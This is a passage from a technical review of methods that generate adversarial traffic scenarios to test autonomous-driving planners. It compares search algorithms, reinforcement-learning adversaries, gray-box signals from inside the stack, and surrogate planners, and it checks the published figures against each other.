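1. It picks the vehicle nearest to the ego vehicle and samples 200,000 random paths for it with the bicycle model. It deletes every path that leaves the road, hits another road user or collides with the path that the human driver took in the recording. If fewer than 100 paths remain, it moves on to the next-nearest vehicle.
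2. It proposes a perturbation. This can shift the vehicle's starting position by up to 5 metres, its speed by up to 5 m/s and its heading by up to 45 degrees, and it sets the acceleration and the change of curvature at each later time step.
3. It computes the resulting path with the bicycle model and replaces it with the closest path on the list from step 1.
4. It edits the lidar recording to match the vehicle's new path.
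5. It runs the stack on the edited lidar and receives a five-second plan.
6. It scores the plan, stores the path with its score and returns to step 2 until the queries run out. The path with the highest score is the result.

The score has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \ell_{\text{IL}} + \sum_t \ell^{\,t}_{\text{col}} + \sum_t c^{\,t}$$

The first term of the score grows as the plan departs from the human driver's path, the second as the plan collides with other road users, and the third with lane violations and harsh acceleration. Wang and colleagues left out the third term in most experiments. The collision rate of P3, a planner that forecasts which parts of the road will be occupied, was 29.5% with that term and 32.0% without it. A score that measured only the closest distance to the ego vehicle gave 13.5%. A tester with a small budget should therefore think about the score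 before the search algorithm.

Step 3 projects the perturbation onto a list of allowed paths, which keeps the adversary from touching the human driver's recorded path. That path remains a way out, so every AdvSim scenario is solvable by construction, whereas KING has to check solvability afterwards. The projection also often maps small changes in the perturbation to the same listed path, and therefore to the same score. The score then changes in jumps, which makes it hard to estimate a gradient from small trial changes.

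Step 4 takes little compute only because the test is open loop. The ego vehicle's path stays fixed during the search, so AdvSim can compute the lidar background once and reuse it. In closed loop, the lidar would scan the background from a new position whenever the vehicle deviated from that path.

### Why 75 queries beat 1,600

Wang and colleagues compared five search algorithms on P3, which collided in 8.5% of the original scenes. Two of these, Bayesian optimization and Bandit-TD, were also in KING's comparison. Of the other three, genetic search keeps a population of scenarios and recombines the best, NES (natural evolution strategies) estimates a gradient as Bandit-TD does, and random search tries one change at a time. The last column of the table shows the queries per scene divided by the rise in the collision rate above 8.5%.

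| Search | Collision rate | Queries per scene | GPU-hours per scene | Queries per extra collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 28.5% | 75 | 0.06 | 375 |
| Genetic search | 23.3% | 1,600 | 1.33 | 10,800 |
| NES | 19.1% | 400 | 0.33 | 3,800 |
| Random search | 14.7% | 100 | 0.08 | 1,600 |
| Bandit-TD | 14.6% | 100 | 0.08 | 1,600 |

The algorithms used different numbers of queries because Wang and colleagues set no common limit, so each number follows from the algorithm's own settings. The genetic search kept 32 scenarios for 50 generations, which makes 1,600 queries. NES took 20 steps with 10 samples each, which would account for its 400 queries if it tried every sample in both directions. Random search ran for 100 iterations. The table therefore doesn't show how the algorithms would rank at an equal number of queries, but Bayesian optimization performed best with the fewest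 queries. Genetic search used 21 times as many and found fewer collisions.

Bayesian optimization spent its first 20 queries on fitting its statistical model of the scores (the score model), a Gaussian process. For any untried perturbation $\delta$, this model gives a predicted score $\mu(\delta)$ and an uncertainty $s(\delta)$, which is small near perturbations already tried and large far from them. The next query goes to the perturbation with the highest value of

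$$\mu(\delta) + 3\,s(\delta)$$

Suppose one candidate has a predicted score of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted score of 8 with an uncertainty of 3. Adding three times the uncertainty to each score gives values of 13 and 17, so the search tries the second candidate, even though the first has the higher predicted score. The search uses all of its past results for every choice, while random search keeps only its current position.

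Bayesian optimization works well only when the search has few variables. Its score model predicts from nearby results, which become rarer as dimensions are added. With 75 queries, a tester can try about nine values per axis in two dimensions, but only two per axis in six. An AdvSim perturbation has four numbers for the starting state and two for each time step, and AdvSim attributes the method's success to this low dimension and to a score too uneven for gradient estimates. In KING's experiments, where a single adversary has 160 controls, Bayesian optimization did no better than random search (65% against 67%). The two set-ups also differ in planner and budget, so dimension is probably only part of the explanation.

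Another of their experiments is consistent with this. When the search controlled two vehicles instead of one, P3's collision rate rose from 32.0% to 33.5%, but with five vehicles it fell to 26.9%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the sampled lists of paths were too small and that permissible combinations of paths are harder to find with more vehicles. Searching more dimensions with the same query budget would also lower the rate.

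The collision rate for P3 under Bayesian optimization is 32.0% in AdvSim's main results but 28.5% in the comparison above. The two should match, since AdvSim states only one query budget, 75, and it gives no reason for the difference. The distance from the human path, the lateral acceleration and the jerk are identical in both places to the second decimal, so one of the collision rates may be left over from an earlier draft. The gap is about 14 of the 409 test scenes and doesn't change the ranking. AdvSim also tests each planner's scenarios on the other planners, and those results start from the 32.0% figure.

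### Adversaries that learn while they drive

AdvSim starts from scratch on every scene and returns a fixed path. Reinforcement learning instead trains a reactive adversary policy over many runs by rewarding actions that lead to good outcomes.

Adaptive stress testing, which aviation researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, uses this idea to look for the most likely failure. The adversary chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at each step, for instance a change in a car's acceleration, and a model of ordinary traffic gives the probability $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of that disturbance in state $s_t$. The total reward is

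$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ M + d_{\min} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is a large penalty and $d_{\min}$ is the closest distance reached. The sum of the logarithms is the log-probability of the whole sequence, so among all the sequences that end in a failure the likeliest one earns the most. The distance term shows the adversary, before it has found any failure, which runs came close.

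If ordinary accelerations follow a normal distribution, five steps that are each one standard deviation from the average carry a total penalty of 2.5 points, while a single step five standard deviations away carries 12.5. The adversary therefore learns to drift steadily into the ego vehicle's way rather than swerve at it. The method needs only black-box access to the stack, and a failure found in a simulator that takes little compute can be the starting point for a search in one that takes more. But the method depends heavily on the traffic model. If the model underestimates how often drivers brake hard, the search will score a common failure as rare.

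*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces likelihood with physical feasibility. It trains an adversary to put the ego vehicle at high risk in situations that the ego vehicle could still survive. Every 0.1 seconds it computes two numbers, one of which is a feasibility score. This score compares the current gap with the distance the vehicles need to stop at full braking, and adds credit for the room the ego vehicle could gain by steering. *ScenePilot* treats the collision as unavoidable when the score is below zero.

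The other number is the risk to the ego vehicle. No formula gives it, because it depends on how this particular planner drives, so a small network learns it during the search. The network takes six features of the encounter, and its training target is

$$y_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{collision at } t] + 0.95\,\hat\Phi(s_{t+1}) + 0.95\,F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t), \qquad F = 1/d$$

Here $\hat\Phi$ is the network's own output and $d$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary. The first two terms pass the signal of a crash backwards in time. If a crash is certain, the state one second before it gets a risk of about $0.95^{10} = 0.60$, and the state three seconds before it gets 0.21. Because collisions are rare, the distance terms give the network a training signal between them, and Ruan and colleagues add $F$ back afterwards to recover the risk. ScenePilot's network estimates the risk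 at a given moment in a run that is under way, whereas the score model in Bayesian optimization predicts the outcome of a whole untried scenario. The network learns from collisions and distances alone, so the tester doesn't need to see inside the planner.

The adversary then maximizes risk while keeping feasibility above a threshold. The training update rewards restoring feasibility if it has dropped below the threshold or will at the next step, and rewards risk otherwise. During training, Ruan and colleagues cycle the threshold through eight levels between 0 and 0.35. The share of training runs that ended in a collision was 38% with thresholds up to 0.1, 11% between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35, so most of the crashes lie close to the physical limit.

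That limit depends on the braking ScenePilot assumes. It allows the ego vehicle a deceleration of only 3 m/s², at which a car needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s. Emergency braking on dry asphalt can reach about 8 m/s², which shortens the stop to 6.3 metres, or 11.3 metres with half a second of reaction time. The scenarios that pass are therefore solvable with a fair margin, but the search discards harder ones that a good planner should also survive.

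On SafeBench, a set of eight standard traffic situations in CARLA, the ScenePilot scenarios had a mean collision rate of 89.3%, against 83.1% for the best competing method and 58.6% for SafeBench's version of AdvSim. These figures are weak evidence about capable driving stacks, because Ruan and colleagues averaged them over three planners that each receive only four numbers. Only one of those numbers concerns other traffic, and it indicates whether there is a vehicle in front, so the planners can't detect a car approaching from the side. The scenarios were also selected as the ten most dangerous of the 3,000 training runs on each route.

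A more demanding comparison used CARLA's built-in autopilot as the source planner. In 100 left turns across oncoming traffic, ScenePilot's scenarios made the autopilot collide 11 times and KING's 9 times. When the scenarios were replayed on AIM-BEV and TransFuser, the planners from KING's experiments, ScenePilot's caused collisions in 15% and 16% of cases respectively, and KING's in 0% and 4%. A rule-based CARLA driver collided in 77% of cases in each set. The differences between planners are far larger than those between the two search methods.

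The effect of the learned risk signal is easier to isolate. When Ruan and colleagues removed it and kept only the feasibility limit, the collision rate for the same three weak planners fell from 93% to 75% in the red-light situation and from 91% to 74% in right turns.

### Signals from inside the stack

A stack's driving is often a poor guide for a search because it doesn't change until the failure is there. The planner either stops or drives on, and a scenario that almost made it stop looks the same from outside as a harmless one. With gray-box access, the tester can use internal signals that change earlier:

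- From the detections, the search can score how late the stack notices the adversary and how far the detected position is from the true one.
- From the predicted trajectories, it can score the gap between the stack's forecast and the path the adversary will really take, which the tester knows because the search chose it. If the gap is large, the planner is preparing for the wrong future.
- Many planners compute a cost for each of a set of candidate plans and drive the cheapest. If the chosen plan costs 10 and the cheapest colliding plan costs 14, the margin is 4. A scenario that shrinks the margin to 1 is closer to a crash, even if the vehicle drives exactly as before.
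- Planner code shows which conditions lead to a given decision and how far the current inputs are from meeting them.

A score that uses more information about the planner can find fewer collisions. Wang and colleagues also tried the loss function from P3's training as the score. This max-margin loss compares the costs that the planner gives to the human driver's path and to other candidate plans, so a tester needs to see those costs to compute it. It led to a collision rate of 18.3%, compared with 32.0% for the score that uses only the finished plan. This is probably because the loss measures how badly the planner ranks its plans, and a bad ranking often does not lead to danger.

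The best evidence for using an internal signal comes from PlanFuzz, a fuzzer that attacks the planning code of open-source driving stacks. A fuzzer mutates inputs automatically and keeps the ones that bring the software closer to a fault. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for scenes in which a stack stops or gives up a necessary manoeuvre for no good reason. They identified these failures with rules based on ordinary driving norms. For example, a car following its lane should keep driving if every stationary object is off the road.

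One flaw in Apollo shows how the internal signal works. The planner adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres around every roadside object, computes the free width between the objects on the left and the right, and treats the lane as blocked if that width is below 2.11 metres, the width of the car. City lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 metres. If two cardboard boxes stand off the road, each at a distance $g$ of less than 0.4 metres from the edge of such a lane, the planner computes a free width of

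$$2.7 - 2\,(0.4 - g) = 1.9 + 2g$$

When the boxes are 30 centimetres from the lane edge, the free width is 2.5 metres. It falls to 2.3 metres at 20 centimetres and 2.1 metres at 10 centimetres, where the car stops for good in an empty lane. A tester watching from outside sees normal driving in the first two cases. If the search placed both boxes at random within 2 metres of the lane, about one attempt in 180 would trigger the stop, provided the boxes were also close enough to each other along the road. A search that can read the free width can use its decrease to choose which way to move the boxes.

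PlanFuzz finds such quantities semi-automatically. A developer marks where the code makes an unwanted decision, which took Wan and colleagues less than an hour and 50 lines of code. The tool then traces which conditions the marked code depends on, records the values in those conditions during each run, and adds up how far those values are from making the marked code run. A genetic search selects the scenes with the smallest total.

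Wan and colleagues ran the tool on three planning modules from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source stack, and found nine previously unknown flaws, seven of which can stop the car permanently. They then replaced the tool's main parts one by one with simpler alternatives. The search got significantly worse for almost all nine flaws, by a factor of more than 3.5 on average, and sometimes failed to find the flaw. This factor covers all the replaced parts, including the method for placing objects legally, so the internal distance alone may account for less. Autoware has a similar flaw with an even larger safety margin, although its code is quite different. The box scene thus exploits a design habit that two independent teams share, and such a scene is more likely to transfer than one that depends on a single planner's timing.

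Wan and colleagues call their access white-box because they have the source code. But PlanFuzz works like a gray-box method, because it uses queries and internal values and computes no gradients. It feeds recorded inputs straight to the planning module, so the search needs no simulator but doesn't test whether the perception module would detect the boxes. Wan and colleagues tested three of the flaws in end-to-end case studies with simulation and real sensor recordings.

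*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives test scenarios from the code of Apollo 7.0. Apollo's planner first sorts the situation into one of 14 categories, such as following a lane or turning at a traffic light, and each category has its own procedure. Kim and colleagues extracted the 80 possible switches between categories from the code and could stage 30 of them on the simulator's maps. They combined these 30 with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle to create 712 starting scenarios, which they then mutated with a genetic search.

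In 20,635 runs, Kim and colleagues found 520 dangerous or failed drives, about one in 40. During the search they scored only the driving, using the average gap to the other vehicle and the ego vehicle's position and heading in its lane. Afterwards they used the internal messages to sort the 520 cases by cause and found 15 faults. They patched four of these, and the failures disappeared.

In at least 407 of the 520 cases, the car didn't collide but got stuck, failed to reach its destination or didn't complete an emergency stop. A search that scores only collisions would have counted all of these as safe. In one case, the car stopped because the planner refused to consider a lane change when the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and its limit was 3.8 metres. An outside observer would have seen only that the car stopped, and the tester could trace the failure to one constant in one stack on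 one map only because of the internal messages. Kim and colleagues report that their tool finds more critical scenarios than two baseline algorithms in the same time, but a comparison of whole tools can't show how much of the gain comes from using the planner's code.

*MoDitector* uses the diagnosis to guide the search. Its test for the module responsible for a collision produces a root-cause score, which determines which scenarios the fuzzer keeps and how it mutates them. The tester can therefore search for collisions caused by, say, prediction errors and exclude those caused by the planner. This helps with transfer, because crashes caused by one lidar detector are of little use to a tester who wants scenarios for a stack with different perception software.

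### What one run costs

The time each run takes usually determines which of these methods a tester can use. The table shows how many scenes each method can search in one week (168 hours) on one graphics card, for four run times. AdvSim's open-loop runs take 3 seconds each, calculated from its GPU-hours. ScenePilot's training took 18 seconds per run on one route. The 60-second figure is an assumption for a complete stack that runs in real time through a 20-second scene, including start-up and scoring. The generated video in the experiments of Seyam and colleagues took 1.4 hours per run.

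| Method (runs per scene) | 3 s per run | 18 s | 60 s | 1.4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization (75) | 2,700 | 450 | 134 | 1 |
| KING, direct gradient (about 95) | 2,100 | 350 | 106 | 1 |
| Random search (100) | 2,000 | 340 | 100 | 1 |
| NES (400) | 500 | 84 | 25 | 0 |
| Genetic search (1,600) | 126 | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Learned adversary, as in ScenePilot (3,000 per route) | 67 | 11 | 3 | 0 |

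At 3 seconds per run, every method is practical, and a tester can choose by other criteria. At 60 seconds, the choice matters a lot. If AdvSim's success rates carried over, a tester would find about 27 additional collisions in the week with Bayesian optimization, 6 with random search, 3 with NES and 1 with genetic search. The numbers would probably be lower in closed loop. KING's direct gradient is also practical.

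An internal signal reduces the number of runs a method needs. If it made genetic search 3.5 times faster, as the replaced parts did on average in PlanFuzz, the search would need about 460 runs instead of 1,600, and the tester could search 22 scenes instead of 6 at 60 seconds per run. That is still far fewer scenes than with Bayesian optimization, but genetic search works better in the large search spaces where the score model fails. A tester with a modular stack can save more time by following PlanFuzz, running only the planning module during the search and using the slower full runs to confirm what it found.

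A learned adversary looks very inefficient in this comparison, but training it is worthwhile if it also works on new routes, or on a new version of the stack, without being trained again. ScenePilot kept ten scenarios from the 3,000 runs on each route, or 300 runs per scenario, slightly fewer than the 375 queries that Bayesian optimization needed for each extra collision in AdvSim. The two figures are not directly comparable, because ScenePilot's adversary was trained against much weaker planners. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each route, so their results don't show whether a trained adversary works on new routes.

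At 1.4 hours per run, the week allows 120 runs. That is enough to search one scene with Bayesian optimization, or to try 120 finished scenarios from elsewhere once each. A tester with so few runs has to search against something faster to run than the real stack.

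## Searching against a surrogate planner

If the real stack is too slow to search against, doesn't provide gradients, or is closed to outsiders, a tester can search with a surrogate planner driving the ego vehicle and use the real stack only to test the resulting scenarios.

Researchers also use "surrogate" for a model that predicts how dangerous an untried scenario would be without simulating it. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes work by Abdessalem and colleagues on encounters between a car and a pedestrian. They fitted one such model to each of three danger measures: the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning area of the car's sensor, and the shortest time to collision. These are score models, like the Gaussian process in AdvSim's Bayesian optimization.

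A score model maps a fixed list of scenario parameters to a number without modeling any driving. If the tester adds a second pedestrian, the list changes and the model needs new runs of the stack. A surrogate planner returns a trajectory for any scene in its input format, such as a cut-in or a junction with six cars. If it is differentiable, it also supplies the indirect gradient through the planner's reaction, which rule-based planners and image renderers block.

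Surrogate planners differ in how much of the target planner they use. A generic proxy uses none of it. The tester picks an open planner or driver model that may fail in similar situations. A fitted surrogate is a new model trained on the target's recorded inputs and outputs to imitate it. A surrogate can also reuse the target's weights and replace only the part that makes the target slow.

### The two stand-ins in STRIVE

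Rempe, Philion and colleagues introduced STRIVE in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2022) to attack a planner that the tester can run but cannot differentiate. STRIVE is a standard example of a proxy in scenario search, but it uses two proxies for different purposes. The team first trained a traffic model on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The model describes each vehicle's future by a short list of numbers, its latent vector, and decodes all the vectors together into six seconds of traffic. Vectors that are probable under the model decode into ordinary driving.

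The ego vehicle gets a latent vector too, although the real planner drives it. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. The traffic model decodes all the vectors, which yields a predicted ego trajectory $\hat Y$ as well as the trajectories of the other vehicles.
2. The real planner drives through the scene with those other vehicles and returns its actual trajectory $Y$.
3. The search adjusts the ego vehicle's vector $z$ to lower $\|\hat Y - Y\|^2 - \alpha \log p(z)$, so that the prediction moves towards what the planner did without becoming improbable as driving.
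4. The search adjusts the other vehicles' vectors so that one of them comes closer to the predicted ego trajectory. The gradients for this pass through the traffic model.

In step 4, a vehicle at distance $d$ from the predicted ego position gets a weight proportional to $e^{-d}$. If one car comes within 2 metres and another within 5, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so nearly all of the pull acts on the nearer car. The search also lets that car depart further from ordinary driving than the rest of the traffic. The tester therefore doesn't have to choose the attacker in advance, as AdvSim requires.

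STRIVE uses a generic traffic model, but step 3 repeatedly refits the ego vehicle's vector to the specific planner and scene. KING leaves the planner's reaction out of the gradient, whereas STRIVE approximates it. The approximation provides derivatives, but the real planner still has to drive in every step. For a rule-based planner and ten vehicles, one scenario took six to seven minutes. Estimating gradients from small trial changes instead was about 40 times slower and took several hours per scenario. With a stack that needs a minute per run, each step of STRIVE would take at least a minute.

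STRIVE raised the rule-based planner's collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4%, and Rempe and colleagues found a way to avoid the collision in 86.8% of the colliding scenarios. At the end of the search, the predicted position of the ego car, which is 4.1 metres long, was off by 1.23 metres. This error can misdirect the search, but it doesn't inflate the collision rate, because a collision counts only if it happens with the real planner.

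The second stand-in is the rule-based planner itself, which Rempe and colleagues wrote to represent planners in practical use. It follows lanes but can't change them, and head-on collisions were the most frequent result, which they attribute partly to this limitation. A commercial stack that can swerve would avoid many of those collisions. Searching against a generic proxy usually carries this risk, because the resulting scenarios exploit the proxy's weaknesses, and the tester can only learn whether the target shares them by running the scenarios on it.

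*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough measure of how much a search loses by using a surrogate. It ran AdvSim's search against a simple rule-based planner and against two learned traffic models used as surrogates, SimNet and TrafficSim, then tested all the resulting scenarios on the rule-based planner. That planner collided in 8.5% of the recorded scenes, in 18.5% after the search against itself, and in 16.2% and 16.0% after the searches against the two traffic models. Searching against the surrogates thus produced about three quarters of the increase in collisions produced by searching against the planner itself. That is a lot for models so different from the target, but the comparison doesn't check whether the scenarios are solvable, and attacks that no planner can avoid work equally well with any surrogate. STRIVE's search, which the paper limited to 20 rounds, reached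 only 10.3%, too small a rise for a useful comparison.

Their own method keeps a generic traffic model fixed and adapts only a small score model, a network that predicts how much danger a set of vectors will cause. Collision rates rose for every new planner within 90 warm-up steps. The attacks were mild, though, and led to collisions in 11.0% of scenes with the rule-based planner.

### Copying a planner from its records

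A tester without the target planner's weights can still train a copy on its behavior, which security researchers call model extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) identifies choosing the copy's architecture and choosing the queries as two basic problems, and both are serious in driving.

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) tests copies of an agent on Cart-Pole, a toy task of balancing a pole on a cart. Copies trained with the same family of algorithms as the original reached similar performance, while copies from another family rarely did. Outside testers usually don't know how a commercial planner was trained, so they may not know which family to use. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) uses a copy, trained on observed states and actions, to prepare attacks on the original. Those attacks disturb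 the agent's inputs, whereas an adversarial scenario changes the traffic around it.

The choice of queries matters because ordinary driving records contain almost no near-collisions. A copy trained on them can be accurate in normal traffic and still be badly wrong in the situations that a search produces. An optimizer makes this worse because it moves towards any scene where the copy crashes, even if the target wouldn't. The remedy is to run the target on the scenes that the search proposes and retrain the copy. STRIVE does this on a very small scale, with a single vector per scene. A tester who has only logs can't do this because it requires querying the target.

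Published copies of driving systems tend to cover less than a tester would need. *PILOT* (2020) trains a network to imitate a slow optimization-based planner, with access to that planner during training. In a CARLA example, it took 44 milliseconds per planning stage on average, compared with 175 for the original. It was built to drive a car, not to search for scenarios, and it adds an optimization step after the network to correct errors. A fourfold speed-up would help a tester, but it is far from enough when each run includes generated video.

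The most careful measurement of a fitted copy comes from *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020), by Wong, Zhang and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit. They copied the perception and prediction parts of a driving stack and kept the real planner. They treated the two parts as a black box, recorded its outputs on real lidar data, and trained a network to produce the same outputs from a simple drawing of the scene. The drawing shows the true positions of all road users over time, the map, and the areas hidden from the car. The network learned to reproduce the real system's mistakes, including missed objects and reports of objects that weren't there.

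To test the copy, Wong and colleagues ran a planner twice in each scene, once on the real outputs and once on the copied ones. Recall is the share of collisions in the real-output runs that also occur with the copy. For a learned planner, recall was 74%, against 58% when the planner received true positions instead of the copied outputs. For a car-following rule, the figures were 74% and 32%, but the 32% can't be right as printed, because the same row gives an overlap of 52.9% (scenes with a collision in both runs divided by scenes with a collision in either), and overlap can't exceed recall.

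They don't report precision, but it follows from the other two numbers:

$$\frac{1}{\text{precision}} = \frac{1}{\text{overlap}} - \frac{1}{\text{recall}} + 1$$

For the learned planner, an overlap of 65.1% and a recall of 74.3% give a precision of 84%. A cruder method that adds random noise to the true positions had a recall of 93% but a precision of only about 35%, so almost two thirds of its collisions were false alarms. Testers should therefore check a surrogate's precision as well as its recall.

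These results come from recorded scenes, and nobody used the copy to search for new ones. The method also needs recordings of the stack's module outputs and a planner the tester can run, which a developer's test team or a close supplier has but a competitor does not.

### Correcting a scenario library towards the real vehicle

A tester who can run the real vehicle a hundred times, and sees only whether it crashes, has another option. Shuo Feng and colleagues choose scenarios with a generic driver model and then use the runs to correct the choice. Their goal is to estimate an accident rate with few tests, so common dangers matter more to them than exotic ones. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, give each possible scenario $x$ a criticality, which their later work writes as

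$$V(x) = P(S \mid x)\,P(x)$$

$P(x)$ is the frequency of the situation in real traffic, and $P(S \mid x)$ is the probability that the driver model has an accident in that situation. The scenarios with the highest criticality make up the library.

In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) built a library of cut-in scenarios, each defined by the gap and the speed difference when the other car moves in. They estimated how often each combination occurs from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in a Michigan road study. Their surrogate planner was the Full Velocity Difference Model, a formula for how people follow the car in front. Of 3,420 combinations, 342 entered the library. For the test, they drew 90% of scenarios from the library and 10% from the remaining combinations, then weighted the results to correct for this uneven sampling.

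The vehicle under test does not drive like the formula, so the library is wrong in two ways. It includes some scenarios that are harmless for this vehicle, which waste tests, and it omits others that are dangerous for it, which Feng and colleagues call underweight. The 3,078 combinations outside the library share 10% of the draws, so each comes up about once in 31,000 tests, and a campaign of 2,090 tests has about a 7% chance of trying any particular one. If the vehicle crashes in one of them, the method is still correct on average over many campaigns, but a single campaign will most likely report too low an accident rate.

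The correction estimates the difference $f(x) = P(A \mid x) - P(S \mid x)$ between the accident probabilities of the real vehicle and the driver model. The first 50 tests are split about evenly between scenarios inside and outside the library. A classifier then estimates where the vehicle and the driver model disagree, and a Gaussian process estimates by how much. These steps are separate because the difference jumps abruptly at the edge of the dangerous region, and a single smooth model would blur that jump. The next 50 tests are chosen one at a time, mostly by picking the scenario expected to improve the accident estimate most. Another 21 tests from the corrected library were enough to reach the required precision, for a total of 121 tests, compared with 2,090 for the uncorrected library and 190,000 for simulated ordinary driving.

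Feng and colleagues call the driver model a surrogate model, and here it serves as the surrogate planner. The correction is a score model because it changes the predicted outcome of each scenario but not the driving formula. The method therefore improves the scenarios without making the driver model a more accurate copy of the vehicle.

The factor of 17 between 121 and 2,090 calls for caution because the "real" vehicle was itself a simulated car-following model with emergency braking, and the scenario had only two variables. Twenty-five tests outside the library can outline a dangerous region in two dimensions, but they could not do so for the 160 controls of one KING adversary. Feng and colleagues name high-dimensional scenarios as an open problem for the correction. For libraries without the correction, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*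 (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to handle more variables.

### A surrogate built from the planner's own head

Seyam and colleagues, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, had the weights of the two planners they wanted to attack, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Both take images from six cameras. In each, a large perception network turns the images into a set of features $c$, and a planning head turns the features into a trajectory $\tau$. Only the perception network needs images, so only it makes the search expensive. The surrogate replaces it with a small network, the adapter $A_\theta$, and keeps an exact, frozen copy of the planning head:

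$$\hat\pi(b) = f_{\text{head}}(A_\theta(b))$$

The input $b$ describes the scene with true positions: the boxes and past motion of other road users, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the navigation command. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, while the full planners have 86 and 92 million. The design assumes that the planners fail in the planning head, not in perception, which fits the finding that both planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions.

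To train the adapter, Seyam and colleagues ran each planner on nuScenes and stored the features and the trajectory for every sample. They then minimized

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \|A_\theta(b) - c\|^2 + 0.1\,\|\hat\pi(b) - \tau\|^2$$

The first term trains the adapter to produce the features that the head would have received from the real perception network. The second compares the resulting trajectory with the real one. Both terms are useful because the head may react strongly to some small errors in the features and hardly at all to others. DiffusionDrive's head also chooses among several candidate trajectories. A hard choice has no useful gradient, so a smooth one replaces it.

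The search optimizes the acceleration and steering of one adversarial vehicle, as in KING, but the gradient also passes through the surrogate's reaction. To find different kinds of failure, Seyam and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm. It divides the possible attacks into a 5-by-5 grid by time gap at contact and angle of approach, and keeps the attack in each cell that comes closest to the ego vehicle. Each starting scene gets up to 60 optimizations of 40 gradient steps each. Only the closest attack from the whole grid enters the data set, so most of the variety found within a scene is lost, and the variety in the final set of 50 comes from the different starting scenes. Keeping the attacks from the other cells as well would give testers a broader set of failures.

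The search with the surrogate took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering the finished scenes takes another 70, for a total of about 100. A search with the real planner would take an estimated 4,300 GPU-hours, roughly 43 times as many, which corresponds to about 60 video renderings for each of 50 scenes at 1.4 hours each. The difference is probably larger for searches of equal quality, because 60 renderings allow only 60 trials per scene, while the surrogate allows up to 2,400 gradient steps.

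### What the surrogate misses

Seyam and colleagues compared each surrogate with its planner on 5,119 samples of recorded traffic. The average distance between SparseDrive's trajectory and its surrogate's was 0.62 metres, about the same as the distance between SparseDrive and the human driver (0.61). For DiffusionDrive, the two distances were 0.64 and 0.58 metres. The surrogates are reasonable copies, but their errors are large enough to turn a near miss into a collision or the reverse.

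A search depends more on whether the surrogate collides in the same samples as the planner. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the real planner's plan collides | 82 | 68 |
| Samples in which the surrogate's plan collides | 78 | 55 |
| Samples in which both collide | 47 | 37 |
| Precision | 0.603 | 0.673 |
| Recall | 0.573 | 0.544 |
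| Real collisions that the surrogate misses | 35 | 31 |

A collision by the surrogate is strong evidence that the real planner will also collide. It makes a collision by the real planner 38 times as likely as in an average sample for SparseDrive and 51 times as likely for DiffusionDrive. The absence of a surrogate collision is much weaker evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance that the real planner collides only from 1.6% to 0.7% for SparseDrive and from 1.3% to 0.6% for DiffusionDrive.

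If these rates also held for searched scenes, a tester who found every failure of the surrogate would still miss 43% of SparseDrive's failures and 46% of DiffusionDrive's. Repeating the search would not help, because the surrogate makes the same errors each time. A weakness that appears in several scenes is more likely to be noticed. With a recall of 0.544 and independent errors, the surrogate would miss all three scenes of a weakness that appears in three about 9% of the time. But the errors are probably not independent, because the same adapter distorts similar scenes in similar ways.

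Seyam and colleagues consider a low recall acceptable because a missed failure only reduces the coverage of their training scenes. That is reasonable for collecting fifty useful scenes, but low recall would be a poor basis for a safety claim, where a missed failure is the most serious error. The rates are also uncertain. With 82 and 68 collisions, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.65, and neighbouring samples often come from the same drive, which widens the range. The test used unmodified recordings, and no experiment measures how many successful attacks the surrogate misses.

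The attacks that the search found were tested directly on the real planners, without any extra training. SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 of 50 rendered scenes (64%) and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50 (52%), compared with less than 2% in ordinary traffic. These must be open-loop collisions, because the clips are finished videos rendered along the escape path and the planner's decisions could not change what it received. The collision rates could be lower or higher with the planner in control.

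The attacks may have failed in the other 18 and 24 scenes because the adapter was wrong or because the planner extracted different features from generated video than from real images. Some attacks may also have only come close, since the search ranks them by distance.

### Training on the other planner's scenes

If a surrogate carries information specific to one planner, the scenes it finds should be most useful to that planner. Seyam and colleagues tested this by training each planner on its own 50 scenes and on the other planner's 50. The table shows collision rates, averaged over three training runs, on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark of stationary, frontal and side encounters. It also includes results for training on 50 scripted scenes with stationary and oncoming cars, made without a search against either planner.

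| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Found against the planner itself | 12.2% | 19.2% |
| Found against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 34.3% |

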